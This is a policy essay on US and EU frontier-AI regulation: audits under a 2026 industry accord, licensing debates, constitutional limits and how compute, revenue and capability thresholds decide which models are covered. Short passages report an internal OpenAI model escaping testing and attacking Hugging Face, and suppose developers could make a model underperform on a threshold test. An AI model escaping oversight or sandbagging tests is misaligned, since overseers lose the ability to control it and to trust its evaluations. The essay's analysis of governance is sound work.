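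However, securities law protects people who buy and sell securities, and a company can often satisfy it by disclosing a danger without reducing it. Basu cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning may protect the company from a claim that it misled shareholders, but it doesn't protect a hospital that a model attacks. The threat of lawsuits could even encourage a company to give its auditor a narrow assignment, since a narrow audit produces fewer damaging findings.

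### The December deadlines

The accord set no dates, but in early December the six companies agreed on some with the task force, Stan reported. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting.

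The six companies must hire auditors by December 31, but they have no deadline for finishing an audit. Stan's report doesn't name an auditor for any of them.

The accord also does not establish who may judge whether an auditor is qualified. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it does not specify what qualifications an auditor needs, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the deadline with very different audits. One might hire a team of experts and give it full access for six months, while the other might hire a firm that helped design its controls and ask for a brief review of a few of them.

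Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial relationships, and have the quality of their work checked independently. She also wants reports to state what the auditor did not examine, so that customers do not mistake a narrow review for a general endorsement. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would gain if such standards became normal. But the gap she describes is real, because each company currently decides whether its own auditor is good enough.

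Auditors' skill is a particular problem because the job combines two professions. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand attacks and model behavior, while audit firms know how to examine internal controls and evidence. Neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. State law provides little guidance so far, because California's criteria may not be ready until 2028 and Illinois does not officially check auditors' competence in advance.

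### The Council on Foreign Relations critique

A week after Hassabis's essay, three specialists published a more demanding design, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a body modeled on FINRA could be reasonable, but they doubt that copying FINRA's structure would be enough.

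The first concern about oversight funded by the industry is whether it would be independent. The funding model has been compared to that of credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis took fees from the companies whose securities they rated. A public majority on the board may also weaken over time if the public members acquire conflicts of interest.

Their main remedy is to separate three jobs that Hassabis would give to one body. Neutral funders, not AI companies, would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". The industry would pay for shared testing tools through an engineering organization such as MLCommons. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. For example, RAND could contribute its experience with classified research, and the Center for Democracy and Technology could contribute its knowledge of civil rights.

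This would keep companies from paying the people who define danger, while still using the companies' money and engineers. The proposal doesn't specify where the neutral money would come from. Congress is the obvious source, but relying on it would bring back the budget fights that industry funding is supposed to avoid. Companies could also keep some influence through the shared testing tools. If those tools could not test a model over several days of work, for instance, evaluators might miss dangers that appear only on long tasks.

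Independent evaluators can do little if they cannot see the models. Companies now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and can refuse it. Nguyen and colleagues propose that each company make a single commitment, lasting several years, to provide both funding and access to its models, including those it uses only internally. This would prevent a company from quietly cutting off access while it continued to pay and take credit for the funding.

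Secrecy is a harder problem for an AI evaluator than for FINRA. A brokerage examination may reveal fraud, while a model evaluation may reveal a new way to attack a power grid. Foreign spies would also have a strong interest in a body with early access to every leading model. Intelligence agencies could take over the work to protect it, but the public would then learn very little. Without the agencies' help, evaluators might miss threats known only from secret sources.

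Under the proposal, a small group with security clearances could use intelligence to improve the tests, but the government would not write them. The public would see overall ratings, each company would see confidential findings about its own models, and only cleared officials would see the most dangerous details. These categories would be set before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more when no one has set limits.

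The science of measurement is also immature. Models can become too capable for a benchmark or change after a test, and evaluators often do not report how uncertain their results are. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a particular model at one point in time. This approach fits the accord, under which auditors examine controls, better than it fits Hassabis's plan, under which each frontier model would have to pass. Certifying processes or auditing controls would not guarantee that a model is safe.

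The authors doubt that European and Asian allies would accept an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards. The American public may also distrust evaluators who study cyberattacks and weapons but ignore jobs and privacy. The authors would give allied governments and public-interest groups seats from the start and reserve money for research on people's rights. A broader mandate might win more trust, but it would also give a new body more to do before it had mastered its first tests.

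*Financial Crises Teach Us...* (Steele, 2026), written for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, is more skeptical of self-regulation. Steele accepts that self-regulatory organizations could be part of AI regulation but never all of it, and warns against a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense.

### From voluntary to compulsory

Kahn reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads the safety nonprofit LawZero, saw the practical case for starting with volunteers. But Bengio said "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, a step Hassabis had left vague. Bengio also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the body's standards.

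Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests had become effective and robust enough, or by when. If developers had seats on the board that decided, they could always find a reason to ask for better tests. The accord is even vaguer, saying only that legislation may eventually make sense.

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, registered with the SEC in 1939, but Congress did not require brokers to join such an association until 1983. Most firms had good reason to join before then, because members could give one another discounts that they had to deny to outsiders. AI developers would have no comparable reason to submit their models unless large customers, such as banks or federal agencies, refused to buy untested ones.

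Congress could shorten the wait by setting a date for compulsory testing in the law that creates the body. The requirement would take effect then unless Congress voted to delay it, and developers that wanted more time would have to ask for it in public.

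## The case against licensing

Many critics don't want any body, public or private, to have the power to refuse a model's release. Some doubt that licensing can work for a general-purpose technology that anyone can copy. Others fear that a government could use licensing to control AI companies. Lawyers add that American courts might strike down a licensing law. These objections are independent, so someone who thinks licensing is workable may still consider it unconstitutional.

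### Harm that depends on use

In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that a license binds only the developers who apply for one. To find the others, the government would have to monitor data centers for large training runs, and monitor more data centers as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given level of performance fell 44-fold. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most and would concentrate the market.

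In their longer 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model usually can't tell whether a request is harmful. A fraudster might ask one model to summarize an accountant's public profile and another to write her a friendly email about an invoice. Each request is innocent, and only the fraudster knows the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defenses at the receiving end of the attack, in email filters, browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they would control the purchase of materials and equipment.

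This argument is stronger for fraud than for some other dangers. A test before release can't identify future fraudsters, but it can show whether a model will guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, which few people have an innocent reason to ask for.

Copying is a harder problem. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) discusses SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to keep monitoring their models after release, and which the governor vetoed in 2024. Developers can't patch or recall copies of a model once they have published its weights, or parameters, so such a duty would in practice ban the open release of frontier models. The paper also cites an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by about three months on average. If that gap persists, refusing a license to a closed model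 mostly delays the spread of its abilities.

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access might help in the short run. Three months might be enough for a bank to fix its software, but a small hospital with no security staff might need years. They worry that if the delay proves too short, the government would have to keep dangerous abilities rare by restricting open weights, then online access to capable models, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. They ask supporters of licensing to say in advance where they would stop.

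Imperfect enforcement can still be useful, however. Licensing could keep a dangerous model from millions of ordinary users even if a foreign intelligence service trained its own. It would do much less against a capable open-weight model that anyone could download from abroad.

### Limits of the four main instruments

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues study feasibility more broadly in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They begin in 2010, when advances in synthetic biology led to a congressional hearing and fears that amateurs would build deadly viruses at home. The predicted disasters did not follow. Guha and colleagues warn that a rule on AI can fail to reduce the harm it was written for, or reduce it at the expense of another goal. They find both problems in disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing.

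Disclosure can require information that nobody can supply. For instance, a law might order companies to put a hidden watermark in AI-written text, but experts dispute whether reliable watermarking is possible. Registration needs a threshold, and companies can find ways to stay below it. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia designed slower ones for China that fell below the limit. An AI developer could similarly adjust a model to do badly on the test that triggers registration while keeping the underlying ability.

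Licensing has the same problem with thresholds and also needs a passing standard. A crash test works because it imitates common accidents, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when it is new. Developers also update their models often, so the regulator must decide which updates require a new license. The FDA has started to let makers of AI medical devices carry out some planned updates under the original approval, but those updates cannot extend the device to a different group of patients.

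Auditors lack agreed criteria, and the cost of audits falls hardest on small companies. One audit can also hinder another. A privacy audit may lead a company to delete data on its customers' race, which a later auditor may need to check whether the system discriminates.

Guha and colleagues still recommend that companies report harmful incidents and that third parties audit companies' claims, because both would inform the government without requiring a large new agency. Their findings count against some alternatives to licensing as well as licensing itself.

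Part of their evidence is also out of date. They found that Wikipedia gave much the same guidance on starting a pandemic as 2023 chatbots did. That comparison is a poor guide to 2026 models, some of which can find and exploit software flaws on their own. Their FDA example shows that licensing can work for AI with a defined purpose. The agency had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024.

### Permission as political leverage

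The political objection would remain even if the tests were perfect. A company can't earn money from a model before releasing it, so an official who can delay the release can ask for something in return. *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how the requests might grow. An administration might first ask for proof that a model won't help build a cyberweapon, and a later one might ask the company to explain why the model disagrees with federal policy.

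A licensing official may be able to influence what a model says without threatening anyone. Suppose a company expects a new model to bring in $200 million a week, and the official says the review may take another month. Waiting would cost the company about $800 million, while changing how the model answers questions about the president would cost almost nothing. The public might never learn why the answers changed.

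Government customers already have some of this leverage. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a June 5 directive required federal agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A company can survive losing a government contract more easily than losing the right to sell at all.

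Supporters of licensing reply that officials gained this power in 2026 without a licensing law. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy models that affect national security, and that improvised control "is what happens in the absence of actual regulation". Londoño (2026), a libertarian critic, partly agrees. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, he still considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but he thinks the informal system may be worse because a formal one would at least provide public reasons and allow appeals. He wants Congress to set limits by statute.

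The events of 2026 therefore weakened the claim that governments gain this leverage only by creating a license. They also gave opponents new evidence of how officials use it. A statute could reduce the danger by listing the few risks that justify refusing a license. A statute that let officials refuse any model that was "unsafe" or "against the public interest" would invite the demands that Loesel fears.

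### Whether a model is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech. If releasing a model is speech, requiring a license to release one faces a much harder test in court than requiring a license to sell a drug. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) support approval rules for dangerous models and examine how such rules could survive a lawsuit.

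The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a license to export it. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because he could not freely publish a program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals panel sided with him, holding that his source code, which other programmers could read, was a form of expression. The panel did not decide whether object code, the version that only a machine can use, was also protected. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding.

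Mark and Scher apply this distinction to AI. Engineers write training code and discuss it with one another, so the First Amendment probably protects it. Weights are huge tables of numbers that instruct a machine, and nobody uses them to express ideas to people, so they are probably not protected. A model's answers are probably protected, because a person who uses a chatbot to write a leaflet is still speaking, and readers have a right to receive the leaflet.

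Opponents of licensing think a model can't be separated from its output, because a government that blocks the weights also blocks every answer the model would have given. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argues that the fact that the technology is a large language model should count for "quite a bit" in court (quoted in Zvi, *The Once And Future Fable #5*). The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or AI output is speech, so either side could win.

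### When a permit becomes censorship

A prior restraint is an order that stops speech before it happens, instead of punishing it afterward. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. One test drawn from that case is whether publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material.

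A permit system is easier to defend than an outright ban. A city may require a permit for a parade, for example. But when officials review the content of speech, the system must have clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and the government must justify each refusal. If a court treated AI models as speech, the regulator would have to prove that a model was dangerous, whereas the FDA places the burden of proof on drug companies. The regulator also could not delay its decision indefinitely while it looked for evidence.

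How strictly the court reviewed a licensing rule would depend on what the license tested. If the rule targeted particular subjects or opinions, it would have to pass strict scrutiny, under which the government needs a compelling reason and may restrict no more speech than necessary. The test is easier to meet when a rule targets what software does, regardless of the ideas it expresses. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for breaking DVD encryption was partly speech but upheld a ban on posting it because the ban targeted the program's function.

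A test for hacking ability might qualify for the easier standard, but a test for whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon looks more like a rule about content. Mark and Scher think the second test could still survive, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. A license limited to a few grave dangers, with deadlines and appeals, thus has a reasonable chance in court, though one that examined a model's political views would probably fail.

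### Why Congress would probably have to act

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that wants to decide an issue of great economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly gave it that power. In 2022 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a federal plan to move electricity generation away from coal, because the Clean Air Act did not clearly authorize it. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. An agency that claimed an old statute let it license AI would have to overcome both decisions.

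The Defense Production Act is sometimes suggested as a source of authority, and President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports from AI developers. But Congress wrote it to ensure the country has enough goods for its defense, and Mark and Scher doubt that it could support an order to keep a product off the market.

Even with a new law, an agency could be slow to issue rules. The White House budget office may take up to 90 days to review an important draft rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final version may need another 90 days of review. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. If the agency ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts its own evidence, a court can strike the rule down as "arbitrary and capricious".

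These doctrines are obstacles to licensing by executive decision. They are not a reason for Congress to reject a licensing law, which could also exempt the agency from some of the delays.

### What opponents would do instead

Under liability, an injured person can sue the company responsible. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to test its models, so liability can prevent some harm. But compensation comes only after the injury, and only if the victim can prove what caused it, which would be difficult if an attacker had combined several models. Liability is weakest for the worst disasters. A company worth $50 billion can pay at most a tenth of $500 billion in damage, so it has too little reason to guard against an accident of that size.

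Transparency laws make companies publish their safety plans and test results, which can warn customers and officials before anything goes wrong. After an accident, a reporting duty helps others avoid the same mistake. However, disclosure doesn't stop a company from releasing a model it has described as dangerous, and companies may not report everything. The EU already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. This may be partly because the scope of the duty is unclear.

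Another approach is to regulate uses of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that advocates of this approach want to leave developers free to experiment. A medical regulator can block a faulty diagnostic tool before it hurts a patient, but this is also a form of licensing, applied to a narrower product. Criminals don't ask for approval, so rules on uses work against them mainly through punishment afterward.

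Kapoor and Narayanan mainly emphasize resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Before an attack, companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments can pay experts to find flaws in hospital software. Afterward, backups and emergency plans limit the damage. These defenses work against all attackers, including those using foreign models that no American agency could license. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools were free to everyone, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did.

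But resilience depends on thousands of schools, power companies and small agencies doing their part. The paper concedes that the US government is bad at coordinating this kind of work and has done little of it. Licensing and resilience are also compatible, because delaying a release gives defenders time to make repairs, though they can use that time only if someone pays for the work.

### How 2026 changed the argument

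Supporters of licensing have long argued that waiting for proof of harm is too risky. Mark and Scher note that the United States created the FAA in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. They argue that aviation could recover and learn from that crash, but society might not recover from losing control of a highly capable AI system.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's intentions, a speculative risk. They expected that a system that behaved badly in small tasks would not be given important ones. In July 2026, however, an internal OpenAI model broke out of testing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Leicht emphasizes in *Locked Down* that nobody had told it to. The attack was not a catastrophe, but it weakened the argument that regulators can focus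 on users, since no user had chosen to do harm. It also gave little support to licensing only at release, because OpenAI had not released the model.

Dario Amodei, the most prominent former defender of transparency rules who now wants more, argued in June that the dangers had become concrete enough for binding tests. In another essay, described in the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, he proposes an agreement with China that would require tests before release and limit how fast companies use AI to automate AI development. Such an agreement would partly answer the objection that a license in one country can't stop developers in another, if each side could check the other's compliance.

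Ball has moved less far. He still opposes government approval of individual models, but according to SmarterX, he now wants independent auditors, certified by the government, to check whether each developer follows its own published safety framework. Officials would therefore still decide who is qualified to inspect the companies.

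## How the line around covered systems is drawn, and who can move it

Licensing, audits and reporting duties all need a rule about which models or companies they apply to. Lawmakers have used five kinds of test, based on the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, how much its developer earns or spends, what the developer intends the model for, or whether an official has named it. Most AI laws combine two or three of these. Every test misses some dangerous systems and covers some harmless ones, and these errors change with the technology, so the power to revise a test can matter as much as its original wording.

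### Definitions in force and proposed

Most definitions start with training compute. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the usual American figure, 10²⁶ FLOP, to Executive Order 14110 of 2023, in which President Biden required developers to report on models trained with more compute than that. The order let the commerce secretary change the figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state lawmakers had already borrowed the number and later wrote it into statutes, which a secretary cannot change.

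California's SB 53 has two tiers. Anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP is a "frontier developer" and has basic duties, such as publishing a transparency report with each new model. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's legislature first passed a RAISE Act that used spending on compute to help determine coverage, then rewrote it to resemble California's law. Illinois uses the same two figures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard.

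In Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, after releasing the draft Great American AI Act in June. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees. The bill has three tiers, and spending counts as well as revenue.

| Rule | What it covers | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP | The European Commission can amend the figure, subject to a veto by the European Parliament or the Council. It can also designate a single model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel |
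| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties for developers above $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature. The Department of Technology recommends updates every year from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same two figures | The legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same two figures | The legislature. A state agency reports every year from 2029 and may recommend updates |
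| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP. More duties above $50 million in revenue plus at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and most above $5 billion plus at least $10 billion | An under secretary of commerce can raise any of the figures by regulation. Lowering one would take an act of Congress |
| Anthropic's proposal | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP whose developers have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research | Congress, unless it gives the power to an agency |
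| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Superintelligence, any system with one "precursor" trait, and, for a pause and later licensing, models trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | Congress sets the definitions. A new department would write the rules for advanced AI |

In the EU, a model that passes the figure is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure, but must consider criteria such as the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of business users in the EU. Under the American state laws, coverage depends on the figure alone, so a model at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is outside the law however dangerous it is.

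### Three models under seven rules

The rule of thumb for training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training program works out how to correct the model. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these active parameters.

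Consider three imaginary models, all available in the United States and Europe:

- **Model A** has 200 billion active parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens, which makes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer earns $2 billion a year from AI.
- **Model B** has 1 trillion active parameters and trained on 40 trillion tokens, or 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its developer offers the model free and has no revenue, but investors have given it plenty of money. It has spent $4 billion on AI in three years, half of it in the past year.
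- **Model C** has 30 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens, or 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It learned mostly from Model B's answers. Its developer earns $20 million a year and spends about as much.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Not covered, unless the Commission designates it |
| California, New York and Illinois | Not covered | Outside the large-developer tier | Not covered |
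| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Lowest tier only | Not covered |
| Anthropic's proposal | Covered through revenue | Covered through spending | Not covered |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Paused, or banned if it has a precursor trait | Paused, or banned if it has a precursor trait | Banned if it has a precursor trait |

The developer of Model A earns four times the states' revenue limit but has no obligations to them, because its model used about a third of the compute needed for the developer to be covered. Further training of the same model could change that. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and a program rewards its successes. If the developer used another 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on such training, the total would reach 1.06 × 10²⁶, and the developer would qualify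 as a large frontier developer.

Model B is the most powerful of the three, yet its developer avoids the heaviest American duties because it sells nothing. If the developer earned $60 million over three years, it would move up a tier under the FRONTIER Act and need an annual audit, though the states would still not treat it as large.

None of the numerical tests catches Model C, which may be able to do much of what Model B can.

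### What training compute misses

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time, even if nobody tries to evade it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train this year could be matched two years later with about 1.3 × 10²⁵. Meanwhile, companies keep training larger models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold will cover many models that are ordinary for their day, while models below it gain abilities that only frontier models used to have.

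Distillation speeds this up. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a 32-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba on about 800,000 samples, most of which came from DeepSeek's own much larger R1 model. The small model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a contest for strong high school mathematicians. When DeepSeek had the same model learn by trial and error, without R1's answers, it solved 47%. Training on R1's answers probably took well under 1% of the compute that Alibaba had used to build the small model. The contest doesn't test for dangerous abilities, but the method isn't limited to mathematics.

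New York's 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. Model C would probably have fallen outside that clause too. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, Model C needs about 1.25 million chip-hours, which cost $2.5 million at $2 an hour.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior with very little compute. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. This training would add a negligible amount of compute to a total of 10²⁶ operations, but afterward about 20% of the model's answers to a set of unrelated questions were harmful or hostile.

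It is also unclear who becomes responsible when a second company does the fine-tuning. The Illinois definition adds the compute of the original run to that of later changes. Under a literal reading, a startup that spent $10,000 adapting a copy of Model B could count as having trained a frontier model. Under the European Commission's clearer 2025 guidelines, the second company takes on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For Model B, that threshold would be 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which very few companies would exceed.

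Training compute also doesn't include the compute a model uses after training. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a contest in visual puzzles, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model solved 75.7% of the puzzles at one setting and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much compute to reason about them. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that rules based on training compute would stop working if developers put more of their compute into running models and less into training them. So far developers have increased both, which makes the problem less severe than he feared but doesn't remove it.

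A team of models can likewise do more than any one of them. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a lead model with several helpers scored 90% higher on an internal research test than the lead model alone, though the team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A company that builds such a team from other developers' models does no training, so none of the American definitions covers it.

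The last gap concerns models that a company uses only internally. The July attack on Hugging Face came from an unreleased model. Internal models have a training figure, but some laws apply only once a company offers the model to others. The EU's rules for general-purpose models mostly work this way. The Illinois law, by contrast, requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to send the state a summary of their assessments, normally every three months. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict internal use in an emergency.

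Compute remains in use despite these criticisms because the alternatives are harder to apply. Officials can check a developer's figure against the number of chips and the length of the run. Model A, for example, would use 25,000 chips of the kind described above for about six weeks. How accurate the threshold needs to be depends on the consequences of crossing it. If a developer only has to file a report, covering a few harmless models matters little. If the developer faces a delay of several months, the same mistake is serious, and a compute threshold alone is probably too crude.

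### Testing for dangerous abilities

A rule could instead cover any model that can do certain dangerous things. This avoids most of the problems above, because the rule would cover a small distilled model that can write a cyberweapon and exempt a large, harmless one. But developers can't know whether a model is covered until it exists, and the result depends on how they test it.

Suppose a rule covers models that solve at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 40% chance of solving each task per attempt. With one attempt per task, it scores about 40% and falls outside the rule. With five independent attempts per task, it would solve about 92%. The definition must therefore specify the number of attempts, the tools and the time the model gets. Whoever sets those conditions largely decides which models the rule covers.

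The most ambitious capability test so far is in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Building such a system would be illegal. The bill would also pause work on advanced AI systems, meaning those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules.

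Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The bill would license both the company and its product. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that penalties would include up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

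The definition changed within three weeks. A summary that Sanders and Casar published before the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the bill, a system must exceed human performance in most domains to be covered. The change matters a great deal because many people would say that current models already match humans across a broad range of tasks.

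The "precursor" traits may matter more. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. They include the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
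- give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the list outlaws models already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own statement, in a press release, that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A system that automates research has the listed trait at any speed, even if doubling the pace doesn't count as greatly accelerating research. The deception trait could be broader still, since a chatbot that can bluff at poker can deceive a human.

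If Reason's reading is right, the ban would leave the new department with little to license, because almost any model above 10²⁵ FLOP would have at least one of the traits. Under the sponsors' earlier summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which partly addresses this problem. A developer could perhaps train a model to stop resisting shutdown, but it is much harder to remove the ability to hack without also removing the ability to program.

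A narrower list would avoid this. The bill could set a level for each trait, such as guiding a novice through the main steps of making a known pathogen, and specify what evidence proves that a system has reached it. Casar now favors a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement. That bill would also need to define the term, which the current bill uses once without defining it.

### Regulating companies instead of models

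Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 essay on entity-based regulation proposes that the law instead identify the few companies at the frontier, for example by their spending on AI research, and regulate how they manage risk across everything they do. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that techniques change too fast for any description of a dangerous model to last. Many of the risks also come from a company's conduct, such as how well it guards its models against theft and how it uses them internally.

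Covering companies based on their spending would address several gaps in compute thresholds. A covered company would have to manage the risks of its distilled models, agent teams and unreleased systems, even if none of them crossed a threshold individually. It would also know its status well in advance, because companies plan spending on this scale. Officials would examine perhaps five companies instead of a growing number of models.

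Existing laws reserve their heaviest duties for large developers, but revenue, as a measure of size, is a poor guide to who is at the frontier. A well-funded company with little revenue could train frontier models and have no duties under a test based only on revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, calls this the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder whose new company raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

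The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) only partly fixes this. According to the commentary, the Act solves the problem because its lowest tier has no revenue requirement. But to count as a large frontier developer, a company must have spent at least $1 billion on AI and also earned more than $50 million over three years. The developer of Model B, with no revenue, would have to report safety incidents and publish a transparency report, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit. Replacing "and" with "or" would close the gap, as Anthropic's proposed test does. As Amodei presents it, either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending is enough for a developer whose models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

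The bill counts AI spending whether a company treats it as an expense or an investment. It also adds up the figures for affiliates, so a company could not get under a threshold by moving its research into a subsidiary. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the highest tier as $5 billion in revenue plus $10 billion in AI spending. According to the commentary, only about five companies would reach that tier, and only they would have to hire a licensed evaluator.

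Some bills use the cost of a single model instead. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would cover a model above 10²⁶ FLOP or one whose compute cost more than $100 million. At $2 per chip-hour, Model A would cost about $50 million and would not be covered. Dollar limits have the same weakness as compute limits, because cheaper chips let a developer train a stronger model for the same price.

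The main objection to regulating companies is that the rule would miss Model C. A small developer could distill a dangerous model for a few million dollars, and a rule for companies that spend a billion would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach relies on large companies being the first to develop new dangerous abilities. They probably will be for most abilities that come from scale, which gives governments some time to prepare. But the approach helps little once large companies have shown that an ability is possible and others have copied it. A company rule would therefore need a separate provision for small developers whose models show specific dangerous abilities.

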